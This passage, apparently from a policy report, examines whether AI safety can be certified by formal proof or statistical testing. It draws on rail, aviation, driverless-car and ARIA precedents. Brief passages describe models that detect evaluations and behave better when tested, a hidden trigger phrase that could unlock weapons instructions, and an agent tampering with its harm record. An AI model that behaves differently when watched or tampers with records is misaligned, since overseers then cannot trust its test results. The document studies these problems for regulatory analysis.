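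Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry, sued the ministry in 1991 over its claims about the chip. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on how much a seller must have proved before calling a design proved. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, wrote that the controversy revealed fundamental disagreement about what "proof" meant. Strong evidence of several kinds seemed enough to Kershaw's team to sell the chip, whereas Brock and Hunt expected an unbroken chain of formal proofs.

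An AI law that only required developers to "prove" their systems safe would invite the same lawsuit. To avoid it, the law would have to specify which property the developer must prove, of which version of which software, under what assumptions and with which checker. Definition 3.1 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers some of this by requiring a specification and a world model, but it leaves lawyers to decide which specifications and world models qualify.

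### Proof as one accepted method

French railway engineers used proof successfully on line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998 with no drivers. They wrote the safety-critical software with the *B method*. An engineer begins with an abstract description of what the system must always do, such as keeping trains a safe distance apart, and adds detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version still satisfies the previous one. A program then translates the last stage into ordinary code. The developers completed about 27,800 proofs, most of them automatically, and reported that later testing found no bugs in the code produced this way.

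Because the code came from the verified design, the method removed the gap between design and code that had been a problem under the Orange Book. The railway also suited the method because a signalling system has a limited job, the same operator specifies and runs it, and the software may stay in service for decades.

European standards encouraged mathematical verification without requiring it. EN 50128, the standard for railway software until a successor replaced it in 2023, "highly recommended" formal methods at its two strictest safety levels. A developer who didn't use a highly recommended technique had to justify the alternative. This put some pressure on developers, but a regulator couldn't reject a signalling system just because it had no proof.

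Aviation rules let manufacturers use proofs in place of certain software tests. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, sets out the conditions. The manufacturer must justify its assumptions and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. It must also still run some tests on the actual flight computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380, before DO-333 was published. Under this rule, a manufacturer will choose proof when it is cheaper than testing, so the rule can spread a good method without a mandate, but manufacturers that prefer to test can still do so.

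The best evidence here for premise 4 comes from air traffic control. NATS, which runs it in Britain, was considering a system called iFACTS, to be written in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. At a meeting Thomas attended, somebody objected that if NATS gave the aviation regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always demand such strong evidence in future. This is premise 4 from the regulated company's viewpoint. Although NATS ordered the system anyway, the objection suggests that companies may avoid producing a proof because it could set a precedent, much as carmakers had a reason not to develop the devices that would trigger California's law.

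### Memory-safe languages

The US government has recently pressed software makers to adopt a much weaker kind of guarantee. Programs written in older languages such as C and C++ can read or write memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these errors. Microsoft has attributed about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixes to memory errors. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors through checks by the compiler or while the program runs. In effect, the language guarantees one narrow property of every program without requiring the programmer to write a proof.

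In February 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director urged software makers to switch to memory-safe languages and to use formal methods. That October the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI issued voluntary guidance advising makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish, by 1 January 2026, a plan for removing memory-safety vulnerabilities.

A binding version would, in principle, be easy to enforce. A requirement to write new code in a particular language is a design standard, and an inspector can check it by looking at the code. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked passages, so the inspector would need to look there too. The huge amount of existing C and C++ would be harder to deal with, because companies would have to rewrite or isolate it at their own expense. The agencies asked only for a plan, which is closer to a management-based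 rule.

### Who paid, and how long they waited

The Sizewell B verification was clumsy and late, but it happened because the regulator could hold up a power station that cost more than £2 billion. An expense of £7 million was tolerable beside that sum. DEC, by contrast, had to recover its costs from customers who were free to buy something else. Software therefore seems to get proved correct only when a buyer wants the proof or a regulator can stop the product from being used.

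A successful demonstration doesn't create such a buyer. The US National Security Agency asked Praxis to show that formal methods were practical by building Tokeneer, an experimental system to control access to a secure area. According to Jones and Thomas, the agency found no faults in the software and called the team the most productive it had ever seen. But it ordered no further projects from Praxis, and the demonstration didn't lead to sales of the company's tools.

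A formal specification can help decide who is responsible for a fault, which a quantitative guarantee alone does not do. When Praxis built an information system for London's air traffic controllers, it wrote a formal specification while preparing its bid and sent the client, NATS, more than 100 questions about what the requirements meant. It then agreed to repair any major fault free of charge for five years. Praxis could offer such warranties because the specification showed whether a problem was its own error or a change in what the client wanted. An AI regulator could likewise use a specification to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer who puts the system to a new use.

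The specifications that worked were also fairly narrow. British critics of the Orange Book complained that its top class required both the strongest evidence and the most elaborate security functions, so a simple device with a thorough proof had no suitable class. The DEC kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, far more than anyone could then verify. The international criteria that replaced the Orange Book mostly let developers choose the security functions and the strength of evidence separately.

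Finishing verification in time may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. If AI systems write the proofs, as Dalrymple proposes, the labour that ruled out class A2 could become cheap. But people would still have to agree on the specification and examine the assumptions, and Blacker's evaluation alone took five years. A developer that replaced its model every six months would release ten versions in that time. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring proof only for a small component that stays the same when the model changes, such as a program that checks each order to a DNA synthesis machine against a list.

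## Evidence from testing: how low a failure rate trials can certify

A test is easier to arrange than a formal proof. A regulator can run one on a finished product without reading its code, and repeat it when the maker releases a new version. Even Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can produce a bound under the right conditions. Arithmetic mostly determines how low that bound can be.

### The zero-failure bound

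Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get through them all, p is probably small, because a large p would make such a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a run with a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

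p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Read the other way, the formula gives the number of clean trials that a legal limit would require:

| Limit on failures per trial | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second | Time at one trial per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
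| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 340,000 years |

If a car drives a million miles without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about three per million miles. We can be only about 63 percent confident that the rate is below one per million miles, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

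A company could exploit a test that requires 95 percent confidence, because a system exactly at the legal limit will pass one time in 20 by luck. If the company submits 14 slightly retrained versions of that system, the chance that at least one passes is 51 percent, so the rule would have to count failed attempts. The test can also reject systems that are well within the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials, a system ten times safer has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

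A regulator could allow a few failures in exchange for more trials. Certifying the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials if one failure is allowed, compared with 30,000 if none is. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an exact bound on the failure rate for any number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI controllers trained by trial and error, uses this formula because common approximations are unreliable for failure rates close to zero, where safety limits usually lie. The formula still requires independent trials with the same probability of failure.

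### A million years of testing

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did this kind of calculation for software such as flight controls in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement that the software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that requirement, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

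They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to correct each fault as it is found and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first correction and on under 0.1 percent after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

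The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority of versions produce. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that establishing independence at the required level by experiment would take as long as testing the whole system.

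Later work on software is no more optimistic. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

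Slow systems that testers can run quickly are an exception. The water tank's controller makes one decision an hour. To support a limit of one overflow in 10,000 years, a tester would need 30,000 simulated years without an overflow, or about 263 million decisions. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to simulate, one computer could finish in ten months, and a hundred computers in three days.

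But those years would be simulated, so the result would depend on a world model, as the proof did. The tester would also have to choose how much water people draw off each hour, whereas the proof covered every possible pattern of use. So sampling can replace the verifier here, with a somewhat weaker result, but it still needs a world model.

If the ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons in *Affirmative safety* were an annual limit, showing by observation alone that it had been met would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe.

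### Test miles for driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

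That figure assumes the cars have no fatal crashes. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based their estimates of several billion miles on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures.

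Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now nearly covered that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo still has too few miles to give separate statistics for fatal crashes.

The evidence on injuries is much better. In the RAND figures, reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, though they draw on crash reports it must file by law. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety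 (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles, according to Clubic.

A regulator who had demanded this evidence before allowing the cars on the road would never have received it, because most of the miles came from carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that change as evidence builds up. For example, a city could start with 50 cars in quiet districts and allow more as the upper bound on injuries falls. This is sensible when a city can tolerate a few harms while it learns, but it's a poor way to regulate a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

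### A certificate from sampling alone

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using sampling to certify AI systems before release. In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest probability of failure it will accept, and ε, the range of inputs over which that limit applies. Levy and Perl regard the choice of δ as a value judgment comparable to choosing a speed limit. For a car's camera, ε might include glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise.

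In the second stage, a tester checks the system with two existing statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA. They need the system's answers and confidence scores but not its internal workings. For a network that has to recognise pedestrians, the procedure is:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies of it, within the range ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
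3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, try to rescale them so that they do.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer over a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of images, average the results and add a margin of error. The margin comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

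The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ, and it must pass again if the developer materially changes it. Anyone with access to the system can rerun the test against the same δ and ε, so outsiders could refute a false claim without seeing trade secrets. This gives a regulator much of the benefit described in premise 3, and Levy and Perl argue that the certificate could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act.

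The reported test results come from earlier studies of RoMA. One study used aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for another program to calculate the exact answer. RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of that answer and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Another study added random typing errors to text given to language models. The scores did not follow a bell curve, so RoMA could give no formal guarantee, but its estimates were still close. In two cases, it estimated that the models handled 94.44 and 93.94 percent of altered inputs correctly, and the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84 percent.

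That is good accuracy for failure rates of around 6 percent. But in the second case RoMA underestimated the failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency brake that may fail at most once in a billion hours, and a tenth of a percentage point is a million times one in a billion. For this example, they describe how a tester would proceed but report no measurements. The brake's limit is per hour of driving, while the procedure produces a probability per altered image, and they give no figures for converting between the two.

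The margin of error is a bigger obstacle. Reducing it to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion samples under Hoeffding's inequality. A laboratory that tested a billion images a second would need 73 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Counting only passes and failures would take far fewer samples, since the zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same limit and confidence.

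The bell curve in step 4 lets the tester estimate a very low failure rate from fewer samples, but only by extrapolating. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little beyond three, so the tester has to trust the curve where there are no data. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow set of inputs on which the network fails badly, and so certify an unsafe system. The scheme is better suited to a limit of 1 in 1,000, where the tester could check the curve against the data.

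### What sampling assumes about a general-purpose system

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so its answers to one fixed prompt are independent trials. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the exact formula to the chance of a harmful answer. They tested the same model and prompt at two values of the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The bound from each run is valid only for that prompt at that setting.

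General-purpose systems receive prompts that no tester has listed, and testing one wording may reveal little about how a system responds to another. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. The mix of prompts also changes whenever a customer builds a new product on the model, so testers can't draw a fair sample of the prompts it will receive next year, only of those it has already received.

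Testers can also easily overcount trials. Suppose a tester writes 300 questions and has a computer reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 30,000 results amount to only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The problem is worse for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, because an early mistake affects every later step. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) lists dependence between trials as an obstacle to estimating bounds for agents, and adds that safeguards built on the same language model may all fail together.

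Deliberate misuse is as much a problem for sampling as it was for the aviation precedent. If a phrase found in one in ten billion ordinary prompts makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a test of 3 million prompts will almost certainly miss it, but someone who knows the phrase will succeed every time. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate, which is reasonable for a brake but leaves out much of what people fear from general-purpose AI.

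The parties must also agree on what counts as a failure. American law makes driverless car companies report any contact that causes damage, however slight. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that only 22 percent of 736 such crashes were serious enough for a driver to have to report them to the police. So the same record can produce failure rates that differ almost fivefold. For text, testers often use another AI model to identify failures. If that model misses half of the harmful answers of every kind, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of only 2 in 10,000. If it misses all harmful answers of one kind, the trials support no bound on how often that kind occurs.

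Finally, the system has to behave in use as it did in the test, which Volkswagen's cars did not. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside testers reported that leading models could sometimes detect that they were being tested, and that some behaved better when they did. More trials don't help, because a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass 3 billion of them. A regulator could make the test harder to detect, for example by drawing prompts from real use, but would need some evidence that the system had not detected it.

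### Products that sampling can certify

These assumptions are tolerable for a product that does one job in a stable setting, where nobody gains by deceiving it and people can check its answers. One example is a network that looks for broken bones in X-rays. A hospital can draw past X-rays at random from its own records, and doctors already know which patients had fractures. If the network missed 10 of 2,000 fractures, the exact formula would support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its miss rate, with 95 percent confidence. The hospital would have to test again if it bought a different scanner or the supplier retrained the network.

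Industrial controllers can also qualify if a good simulator exists, and driverless cars can qualify for a limit on injuries, but only after some time on the road. In each case, the limit must be one that a feasible number of trials can verify, usually between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million per trial, depending on what a trial costs.

Even a general-purpose model can meet the conditions in one fixed use. Suppose a bank has a chatbot tell customers the interest rate on their savings, and the supplier agrees not to change the model without notice. The bank can pick 30,000 past conversations at random and compare each answer with its records. If every answer is right, it can claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000 until its customers or the model change. A customer who tricks the chatbot into quoting a false rate does little damage. These conversations would provide almost no evidence that the model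 won't help someone make a nerve agent, because few if any of them would include such a request.

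## Evidence from proofs: what has been certified about AI systems

Sampling can seldom establish that the probability of failure is much below 1 in a million. A proof can establish lower limits because it covers every input, including those nobody would think to test. Researchers have proved that a few conventional programs match their specifications, and have proved narrow properties of neural networks and probability bounds for small learned controllers. For an agent that acts in a world it doesn't fully understand, they have some theorems and a toy experiment.

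### An operating system kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system and controls what memory each program can use and how programs communicate. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what its formal specification allows. This rules out many types of errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. It did not cover timing channels like those that troubled developers under the Orange Book.

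Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), an open letter inviting researchers to apply for ARIA funding. That is about one and a half lines per person per working day, no faster than specialists managed in the early 1980s.

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to build verified software for vehicles. Ammann writes that expert attackers could not break the flight-control software it produced, including software for a manned helicopter. The revision of Dalrymple's thesis makes the more cautious claim that verified *components*, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attack. Much of a vehicle's software can remain unverified in such a design because the kernel isolates it from the critical parts.

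HACMS is good evidence that a proof can hold up against attackers, and few of the other results here provide such evidence. But it concerned break-ins, and nobody derived an upper bound on the probability that the helicopter would crash.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that such proofs have this limit in general. The gap is fairly small for a kernel, because engineers build processors to behave as the manual describes. It is larger when a specification has to describe the weather or a hospital patient, which nobody designed to fit a specification.

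### Narrow properties of neural networks

Neural networks aren't written to match a specification, so researchers usually pick one property and try to prove it. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer for a particular picture as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. For small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance, one standard property is that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer.

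A simple verifier feeds the network ranges instead of numbers and calculates a range for the output, but that range can be too wide. Steve Omohundro, who proposed "provably safe AI" with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023, gave an example in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post summarising his conversations with Ben Goldhaber. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But a verifier that treats the two x's as separate ranges has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it reports a range from −1 to 1. That range is correct but useless, and such errors build up in a network with many layers.

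One remedy is to split the input range. If the verifier cuts it into 100 pieces, each piece gives a range from −0.01 to 0.01. This works well with one input, but with ten inputs, cutting each range into 100 produces 100 billion billion pieces. Better verifiers track how quantities depend on each other and split only where they need to.

An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares these tools. Eight teams took part in 2024, and a verifier named α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. The networks in the competition have ranged from the collision-avoidance networks, with about 300 neurons each, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

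The tools can verify the large classifier only for small changes to particular pictures, and a proof about one picture of a bus does not cover another picture. To get a failure rate from such proofs, a tester would have to sample pictures and count how many the verifier could certify, so the rate would have the usual limits of sampling.

Large language models are even harder to certify. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* warned that range-based methods would produce meaningless bounds for a model with 405 billion parameters, since they already do badly on tiny models with toy tasks. The commenter added that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and that an adversary who could choose the rounding might be able to steer the model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the model is not safe under every rounding, so no method can prove that it is, and the verifier would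 have to assume that the rounding is random.

Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify the large model, because it could write a small program or controller and a proof of its safety. If the model can't do that, he said, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Both may be right for different products, since a pump or a robot arm can run on a small controller that a large model designed, but a company selling a general assistant is selling the large model itself.

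### A score that limits a controller's risk

A learned controller acts again and again in a world that involves chance, so a property of a single decision is not enough. One method gives every state of the system a score, V, that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

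Mathematicians call such a score a *supermartingale*. If one exists, the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is at most V's initial value.

A gambler who enters a casino with £1, can't borrow and finds no game that favours him has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching £10,000. If his chance were higher, he could plan to stop at £10,000 and leave with more than £1 on average, which the games don't allow.

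Suppose a cleaning robot works near a staircase. Every second it moves one step away from the edge with probability 0.9, or its wheels slip and it moves one step closer with probability 0.1. When it is d steps from the edge, let V = (1/9)ᵈ. At the edge d is 0, so V is 1. The average after the next step is

0.9 × (1/9)ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵈ⁻¹ = (0.1 + 0.9) × (1/9)ᵈ = V,

so the third condition holds. A robot that starts five steps away has a probability of at most (1/9)⁵, or 1 in 59,049, of ever falling, however long it runs.

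If the floor is wet and the wheels slip 20 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 1 in 1,024, about 58 times the certified limit. The first proof is valid, but it assumes a dry floor.

A *barrier function* serves a similar purpose for deterministic systems. It is negative where the system starts and positive in every unsafe state, and the verifier proves that its value can never cross zero as the system runs.

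Nobody can guess the right score for a neural controller by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to produce it. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole range of states. If the verifier finds a state where the average score rises, that state goes back into training as a counterexample. The second network can be as opaque as the first, because the guarantee depends only on the check.

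In 2025 Thom Badings and colleagues reported that they could certify in this way, with probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent, that learned controllers would reach a target without entering an unsafe region. At that level the probability of failure is at most 1 in a million, which is strict enough for many legal limits. But the systems were standard test problems with a handful of variables, and the researchers supplied the equations and the noise.

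Size is the main obstacle to doing the same for a power grid. If a verifier divides each variable into 100 slices, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. A grid has thousands of variables. Ammann concedes in the revision of Dalrymple's thesis that a neat formula proving a neural grid controller stable may be unobtainable, and hopes that learned certificates can replace it. ARIA's list of projects under Dalrymple's programme includes one on supermartingale certificates. Two other researchers on that list, Capucci and Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. If that works at scale, a verifier could check each substation separately, provided it also proves the assumptions about neighbouring substations that each check relies on.

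### A harm bound for an agent that is still learning

The robot's certificate requires a known probability of slipping. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) examines what an AI system can guarantee when any of many world models could be true.

Averaging the theories could hide a danger that only the true one predicts, so the method relies on the most cautious theory that is still plausible, as in the example of the three grid models. Plausibility is measured by *posterior probability*, which is how probable a theory is given the evidence.

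The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, and that the true theory is on the list with a nonzero initial probability. The system picks the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the probability of harm predicted by this theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem gives no bound on how many observations are enough, so the guarantee is only asymptotic, which is too weak for a legal rule.

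A second theorem drops the assumption of independence, so it can apply to an agent whose actions change what it sees next. Its proof also uses a supermartingale, in this case 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Because this quantity does not rise on average, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its initial probability.

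The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is never too low.

With 1,024 equally likely theories and 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000, so even a theory with a tiny share of the plausibility can block an action. A legal risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would require much more than 95 percent confidence, because the chance that the bound fails counts towards the risk. Setting that chance, δ, to 1 in 10,000 requires an α below 1 in 10 million.

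The experiment used a game with 1,024 possible theories. An agent has up to 25 turns and pulls one of ten levers on each. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and ten hidden weights determine which features produce reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with the agent's safety. A guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each version of the guardrail.

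When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the agent had few explosions but earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50 percent chance of exploding. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives no assurance in this game unless α is below roughly 1 in 1,000, where the guardrail was so cautious that the agent was nearly useless.

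Even a guardrail that uses the true theory can allow a high total risk if its limit for each pull is too loose. If each of 25 pulls carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion during the game is about 93 percent. Keeping that chance below 1 in 10,000 would require a limit of about 1 in 250,000 per pull.

One advantage of the method is that it could help against an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions until the recorder fails. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail could block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

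Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Researchers need to find ways to avoid excessive caution, correct for errors in the estimates, calculate the posteriors efficiently, and search efficiently for the cautious theory while the system runs. The system also has to work with partial theories, since a full theory of the world is too large to handle, and turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI intended to serve as this kind of guardrail. LawZero does not appear to have published a harm bound for any system in practical use.

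### How much cheaper AI has made proofs

Because a checker rejects any wrong proof, untrusted AI systems can do the searching, and they have become much better at it.

A 2025 benchmark tested whether ordinary language models could write code to meet formal specifications, more than 12,000 in all, and prove that the code met them. Tegmark (2025), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean generally requires more of the proof to be written out. Tegmark also reports that success at automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream (Willison, 2025).

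These tasks are mostly much smaller than an operating system. In a more realistic example, Ammann reports that the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI in 2026 to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. Its team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

That is a useful result about real software, but the property is weaker than it sounds. A compressor that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor made, while an attacker would send a malformed file built by hand. Lean's memory checks protect against many such attacks, but the theorem does not.

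Nobody appears to have published the full cost of an AI-written proof for a system like seL4, but ARIA's budgets roughly indicate what an optimistic funder expects. In 2026 ARIA gave eight cybersecurity projects £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. At £150,000 per person-year, the seL4 proof would have cost about £4 million, so a team that verified a component no bigger than seL4 would save only about a third. ARIA hopes the projects will verify much larger components.

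The remaining difficulty is increasingly the specification. Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Installing verified code is slow too. The 2024 post by Goldhaber described a hopeful scenario in which AI rewrote the world's software from 2025 and its vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared. One commenter doubted this, expecting that programmers' habits would be slow to change and old infrastructure slow to replace. So far, AI has exposed faults faster than people have replaced the faulty code. Ammann reports that in 2026 Anthropic's models found thousands of vulnerabilities in existing software, including one that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing.

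### ARIA's plan for a certified controller

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to go beyond small demonstrations. According to the revision of Dalrymple's thesis, the 2024 aim was to show advanced AI doing valuable work in a safety-critical field under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets through only what it can verify. The three parts of the plan have fared differently:

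| Part | Plan in 2024 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continuing, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, before choosing a winner |
| Applications | Initial projects in fields such as energy and medicine, then a second phase | ARIA dropped the second phase for physical systems and funded eight cybersecurity projects |

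The University of Oxford announced in April 2025 that nine teams across Britain would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses under the applications part of Dalrymple's ARIA programme (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). For the machine-learning part, ARIA's funding page describes a first phase in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals.

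Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he no longer saw much need for a specialised team. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he told colleagues that he would probably select no winner, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

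ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the second phase of applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of offering AI that was much less risky than a general chat service. This made most sense if developers kept their most dangerous models off the open market, because a guarded service is harder to promote when customers can already buy an unguarded one. ARIA's page on Dalrymple's programme now describes rapid progress as "falsifying the hypothesis" that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

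The May 2026 thesis also cites weaker prospects for international agreement on gatekeepers as a reason for the changes. It refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of the changes, but that interview doesn't mention this reason.

ARIA stopped before anyone had tried to build a certified grid controller at full scale, so this history doesn't show that one is impossible. It casts more doubt on the timetable, because AI developed faster than the plan allowed. A regulator waiting for a working example would face the same problem.

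The new direction also suits formal proof. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet. A firewall's world model consists largely of digital messages, which people defined, so it can be far more accurate than a model of weather and demand.

The eight projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call, teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test their work. ARIA has not yet announced any results from these projects. It is also recruiting more teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026. On the physical side, a team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry,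 built mathematical models and chosen promising applications. This is sensible groundwork but still some way from a certified controller. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered in 2024 to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, against projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed. Omohundro declined, saying that he was arguing the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. But another supporter, apparently Goldhaber, accepted a bet of $1,000 against $10,000 on one of them, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it.

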